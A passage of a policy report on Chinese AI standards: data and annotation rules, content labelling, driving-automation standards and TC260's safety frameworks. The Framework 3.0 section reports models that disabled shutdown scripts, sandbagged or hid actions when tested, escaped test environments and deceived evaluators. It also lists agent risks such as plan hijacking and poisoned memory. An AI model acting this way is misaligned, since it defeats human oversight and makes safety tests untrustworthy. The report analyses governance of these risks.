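Two more detailed standards came out and took effect on the same dates as GB/T 45654. GB/T 45652 covers the data for training and fine-tuning. Developers should attach source information, such as a web address or dataset name, to every data sample, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. If another AI system generated a sample for fine-tuning, the developer should also record details of that system. These records let a developer find and remove everything from a bad source, but keeping them for billions of samples is a lot of work.

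The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. CSET points out that "safety" in the draft covers physical safety and protection from disinformation, but also censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

GB/T 45674 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity technology*, 2025) covers annotation, which means tagging or scoring examples so that a model can learn from them. GB/T 45654 has a shorter set of annotation rules. Annotators must be trained and pass an assessment, and they may not review their own work. A reviewer must approve every annotation meant to make a model safer.

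### Labels on AI-generated content

China has turned a general duty to label synthetic content into a binding technical standard. As Sheehan explains, the deep synthesis rules of 2022 already required a conspicuous label on synthetic content that might mislead the public. They did not specify the label's size or wording. TC260's secretariat issued a practice guide on labels in 2023, and the mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, followed in early 2025. It took effect on 1 September 2025, the same day as a set of CAC measures that determine who must apply the labels.

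A visible label must combine "AI", or the Chinese for it, with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". In a text, it can appear at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. On an image, the letters must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. A video must show the label on its opening frames for at least two seconds. For audio, a provider can use a spoken notice or a rhythm of short and long tones that spells "AI" in Morse code.

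The second label sits in the file's metadata, which software can read but users normally do not see. It records that the content is AI-generated, who produced it, and its identification number. Services that generate content must add both labels. A provider may leave out the visible label if a user asks, but it must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep records for at least six months.

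Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata and tell users what they find. They mark content as generated if the metadata confirms that AI generated it, as "possibly" generated if only the uploader declares it, and as "suspected" if the platform only detects signs of AI. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and app stores must ask developers about their labelling.

These rules work best when people have no reason to evade them. A screenshot usually loses the metadata, and anyone can crop out a label in the corner of an image. The measures prohibit malicious removal, but a platform that receives a cropped screenshot can rely only on its own detection software.

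### Driver assistance and automated driving

The standards for cars are the most like ordinary product safety standards, because a laboratory can test the product on a track. MIIT is in charge of them, and the national committee for automotive standards drafted them. SAMR and SAC approved two mandatory standards in the summer of 2026, but neither is in force yet.

GB 47955-2026 covers driver assistance, where the system steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. About 70% of new passenger cars in China had such systems in 2026, according to the MIIT statement in Beijing News's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), and over 30% had a version that helps drive a planned route. The standard has separate requirements for systems that work in a single lane, in several lanes or along a route. It also covers data recording,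 checks on the driver's state, and user training. Inspectors will use track tests, road tests and document reviews. Xinhua's *组合驾驶辅助系统安全国家标准发布* (2026) describes the standard as a technical basis for market access, quality supervision and tracing what happened in an incident.

GB 44721-2026 covers systems that do the driving themselves and is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to level 3 systems, which need a person to take over on request, and level 4 systems, which can drive without that person in set conditions, but it excludes automatic parking. The system must drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive human, according to the MIIT statement in CCTV News's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). A level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over.

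Inspectors will first examine the manufacturer's safety management and its safety file for the vehicle. An independent laboratory will then run confirmation tests on a track, on the road and in simulation, using three recommended standards, GB/T 41798, GB/T 44719 and GB/T 47025. Voluntary test methods thus become part of a compulsory inspection.

This is a much stronger check than a chatbot provider testing its own model with its own questions. Proving that a car matches an attentive driver is still difficult, because the worst accidents are rare and a manufacturer can tune its system to known test scenarios. Data from cars already on the road would help, and MIIT is still working on standards for a system to exchange and manage data on safety events.

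### Why companies follow a voluntary standard

No law obliges a chatbot provider to follow GB/T 45654. The provider must pass the assessment under CAC's Measures, and in principle it could use other methods. But GB/T 45654 states in its introduction that it supports filing, registration and testing, and in its scope section that regulators may use it as a reference. A company with its own method would have to convince officials that the method was just as good. TC260-003 explicitly allowed alternative methods if the company could prove that they had the same effect. But because models become outdated within months, few companies are likely to risk a delay to use a different test.

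By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 generative AI services nationally and registered 435 applications locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 services and 955 applications. The 497 services added in those ten months exceed the 446 added in all of 2025, so the procedure has not kept new services off the market.

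The totals are weaker evidence that the models meet the thresholds. CAC's notice counts services that completed the procedure, but not those that failed or gave up, and it gives no test scores. CSET, which also translated GB/T 45654, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Companies are supposed to repeat their safety assessment after every important update, but outsiders have few ways to check whether they do.

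There is more evidence of enforcement against products already on the market. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. These totals do not show how many products had missing labels, produced unsafe outputs or had never filed. The most useful additional evidence would be independent tests of filed models using a common set of questions, and regular counts of how much AI content on Chinese platforms is labeled.

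### The European and American approaches

The EU gives voluntary standards a clearer legal effect. Under its AI Act, authorities must assume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies can use other methods but must show that these are sufficient. A Chinese provider that meets every threshold in GB/T 45654 has no such legal protection, and CAC can still raise objections.

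The European system has been slow, however. A harmonised standard has this effect only after the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the AI Act, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU has a Code of Practice instead. Zhang and colleagues explain that the code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and those that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. In practice, the code's role is fairly close to that of GB/T 45654 in China, except that a chatbot does not need a European regulator's approval before launch.

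The United States relies on voluntary frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and 2024 generative AI profile help organisations identify, measure and manage risks, but set no pass rates, and a company can ignore them without losing access to the market. But under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence in court if it otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework.

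## TC260's safety frameworks and planned standards for severe AI risks

Chinese standards bodies were writing about AI escaping human control well before chatbots became popular. In April 2019, the general group that coordinates AI standards published a report on the ethical risks of AI. It started from the principles that AI should serve humanity's fundamental interests and that people should stay responsible for what it does. TC260's 2019 white paper on AI security standards dealt mostly with attacks on models, data and infrastructure. A 2023 update also covered large language models.

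In January 2021, TC260's secretariat went further with a practice guide that listed five kinds of ethical risk. One was loss of control, defined as AI behaviour beyond what its developers, makers or users had planned for, understood or could control. This definition covers a delivery robot that drives off a kerb as well as a superhuman system that no one can control. The general group's 2023 guidelines on ethics standards set out ten principles, two of which divide *anquan* into "external" safety (protection from attack) and "internal" safety (the system itself does no harm). TC260's later frameworks use the single word again. All of these documents were voluntary guidance.

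### Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, released on 9 September 2024, lists risks much more fully and divides them into two groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and include models whose reasoning nobody can explain, poisoned training data and flawed chips. Application risks come from how people use the technology, and are sorted into those involving cyberspace, the physical world, ethics and people's beliefs.

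TC260 paired the risks with technical countermeasures and then with broader measures for governments, companies and users. For example, it says developers should explain more clearly the structure, reasoning and outputs of models that are hard to interpret. Many of the countermeasures, like this one, restate the risk as an instruction without specifying a method.

Version 1.0 already covered severe risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. TC260 placed loss of control under ethics, as a possible future risk if AI acquired outside resources, copied itself and competed with humans for power. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, described the coverage of risks from the most advanced models as "substantial".

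TC260 published version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure and added detail to every part, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also added a third category, derivative risks, for effects that spread through society, such as lower demand for traditional labour and emotional dependence on chatbots. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in this version and highlights three changes relevant to severe harm.

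TC260 warned that extremists could obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, partly through models that look up documents while they answer. One countermeasure is to keep sensitive material in these fields out of the training data, but this does little to stop a model from looking up such material later.

TC260 also discussed open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. A flaw in such a model can spread to everything developers build on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. Sheehan and Singer point out that this was the first authoritative discussion of these risks in China, whose government generally supports open models. They found the remedy unsatisfying because TC260 asked only for stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

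The measures on loss of control are more concrete. Humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and systems should have "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote one of the official explainers, thought the discussion of extreme risks was among the most important updates.

Version 2.0 also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on what the system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A scheduling assistant in one clinic should therefore rank far below an agent that runs hospital equipment across a province. TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme.

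These factors suit products already in use better than the most dangerous models. An unreleased model that could help design a pathogen would score high on intelligence, but it would have few users and no particular application, so two of the three factors would lower its level. A regulator worried about severe risks would also need to test what a model can do before anyone deploys it.

### What changed in Framework 3.0

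TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The organisations that worked on it include the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main categories of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with new headings for agents and embodied AI |
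| Grading | None | Five levels, three factors | The same three factors, with more stress on matching measures to the level |
| Loss of control | A possible future risk, under ethics | Human final decision, circuit breakers | Also a present defect of models, with reported cases |
| Main addition | The catalogue itself | Grading, principles for trustworthy AI | A risk management framework for agents |

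Agents account for most of the new material. In an interview with China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, attributes the change to the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks. An agent's actions in software can now have physical effects. In the Chinese text, the appendix on managing agent risks is nine pages long, while all the technical countermeasures in the main text take up about six.

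TC260 describes four ways an agent can go wrong. Someone may steal its credentials, or its owner may give it too many permissions. It may misread the user's intention or let an attacker redirect its plan. The tools it calls may be malicious or return corrupted data. Its long-term memory may contain errors, or content planted by an attacker that affects later decisions. For robots and other embodied AI, the risks it lists include fooled sensors and a fault in one machine that spreads through a whole fleet.

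A more striking change is in the section on defects in the models themselves, which now covers models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide what they can do or refuse a user's instructions. A text box cites industry reports that some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script so that they could continue a task. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 does not name the models. It concludes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable.

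TC260 also covers cyberattacks under their own heading. It expects AI to let unskilled attackers run complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and it expects defences built on fixed rules to fail. It also describes a case with no human attacker, in which an AI agent pursuing a legitimate goal decides to attack a system that is in its way.

In the preface, TC260 says it sees signs that AI is beginning to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this self-improvement could exceed human foresight and control. The statement of principles calls for research into common rules for "catastrophic" risks. But the same passage makes innovation in AI the "first priority", and TC260 promises companies regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some tolerance for error.

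TC260 is also more even-handed about open models than it was in 2025. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot update every copy. But TC260 now also lists weaknesses of closed models, whose makers set the safety rules alone and whose safeguards outsiders can hardly audit. This criticism is fair, and it also suits China, whose leading developers publish their weights. Version 3.0 still names prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a transcript of the state television interview with Wen.

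### How a framework becomes a standard

TC260 has usually moved quickly from a framework to more detailed work. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, it published a draft *AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)*, which listed the existing and future standards needed to implement the framework. The draft grouped them into basic standards, safety management, key technologies, testing and evaluation, and products and applications. The labelling standards it listed were in force by that September. Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading risks.

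| Document | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Standards System (V1.0) | January 2025 | Draft for comment |
| Practice guide on AI emergency response | 22 September 2025 | Issued, voluntary |
| Standard on classifying and grading AI risks | Call for drafters in September 2025 | In draft |
| Practice guide on the security of AI applications, general principles | January 2026 | Draft for comment |
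| Proposals before Working Group 9 | May 2026 | Under discussion |
| Mandatory standard on AI agents | June 2026 | Planned, with drafters appointed |
| Practice guide on security between agents | Summer 2026 | Draft, comments closed in August |

The emergency guide gives companies a way to classify, grade and respond to AI incidents. AI Safety in China notes that the guide does not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. A provider could use it to handle a leak of user data, but it offers much less help if a model has copied itself to an outside server.

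The January 2026 draft on AI applications shows how TC260 hopes to get its ideas into particular sectors. TC260's secretariat lists drafters from the health, education, transport, broadcasting and emergency management systems, as well as from two state banks and from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi. These bodies would have to adapt the grading scheme to hospitals or lending. CAC's data and technology centre helped draft both this guide and version 3.0 of the general framework, so some of the same people are presumably working on both.

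Working Group 9, which TC260 founded in March 2026, discussed 16 proposals in May. A proposal still needs SAC's approval to become a project. TC260 has also published a report on agents. Like the practice guides, the report is not legally binding.

Testing may delay this work more than drafting does. Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacks routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Tests for a model that hides its abilities are harder to write than tests for these familiar security problems, because the model may behave well only during tests.

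In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that China had built an evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Tang Ning, of a cybersecurity industry alliance, suggested that industry groups first collect cases and write association standards, which could later become sector or national standards. This is faster than waiting for SAC, but it lets companies decide first what counts as safe.

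### "Safety", "security" and "loss of control"

The official English title of TC260's framework is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but foreign and even Chinese publications have alternated between "safety" and "security". In September 2024, China Daily (2024) called version 1.0 a framework on AI "security". Two years later, it used "safety" throughout its coverage of version 3.0, including in the odd phrase "supply chain safety". DataGuidance, a legal information service, used "safety" in its headline on version 1.0 and "security" in the article itself.

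The choice between "safety" and "security" matters most when people count standards. An English reader who sees a list of "AI safety standards" may expect tests for dangerous models, but the Chinese list also includes data protection, censorship and defence against hackers. Version 3.0 lists foreign export controls on chips as a risk because they could cut off China's supply. English speakers would normally call this a matter of national or economic security, not AI safety. "Security" can also mislead. A reader of the planned "security requirements" for agents might expect only protection from hackers and miss the provisions for human intervention and emergency shutdown.

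The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is just as broad. In its principles, TC260 asks for action on agents whose behaviour goes out of control and, a few lines later, for AI to remain under human control at all times. The first request would cover an agent that deletes the wrong files. Foreign analysts who find "loss of control" in a Chinese document still have to check whether the drafters meant an office accident or a threat to humanity, and Version 3.0 includes both meanings.

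The entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* in AGORA, an American database of AI laws and policies, lists version 1.0 as "enacted", which makes a voluntary document look like a law.

### Will standards for severe risks follow?

Sheehan and Singer make the best-known argument that the frameworks matter. They compare version 2.0 with NIST's AI risk framework, but expect China to turn its guidance into standards and rules much faster. They think TC260 writes mainly for Chinese ministries and developers. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, and China took a different AI initiative to the United Nations the following week. However, TC260 also publishes an English text and links the frameworks to China's diplomacy on AI.

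Version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework treats deception and resistance to shutdown as things that models already do, and its appendix on agents fits the mandatory standard that SAC commissioned in June 2026. On 10 September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that during a visit to Washington later that month, President Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control, and that China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

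The sceptics can point to what TC260 has finished. GB/T 45654-2025, the main standard regulators use for chatbots, deals with illegal content, discrimination and similar present harms. Its drafters dropped the 2024 document's instruction to watch for severe risks in the same year that the guidance gave those risks more prominence. More recent work has similar priorities. A state-led safety benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

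Chinese officials and experts have not settled how urgent severe AI risks are. AI Safety in China reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considered escape unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that severe risks had risen on the government's agenda but that it had not made up its mind about them. That was the position before Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. In September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* still found that policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable. According to SCSP, China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow development as "fearmongering".

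Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that CAC uses TC260's annual framework updates to keep its influence over AI policy. If so, the frameworks partly reflect what CAC wants to be in charge of, and other ministries may not agree that a newly listed risk is urgent.

Version 3.0 can put pressure on companies even though it has no legal force. Wen compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company, and chatbot providers already follow GB/T 45654 for much the same reason. The courts could add to the pressure. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that under an opinion of the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault, and that more autonomous systems bring a higher duty of care. A company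 that ignored a risk TC260 had described in detail might find it harder to argue that it had been careful, though judges would not have to take that view.

Both sides are probably right about different risks. Standards on controlling agents are likely because CAC wants them, drafting has begun, and companies can already test permissions, logs and shutdown. Much less work is under way on weapons or on AI that improves itself. Neither the 2025 standards for generative AI nor the published outline of the agent standard requires developers to test for abilities in either area before release. Approval of a Working Group 9 project to require such tests would be better evidence of official concern than a fourth framework.
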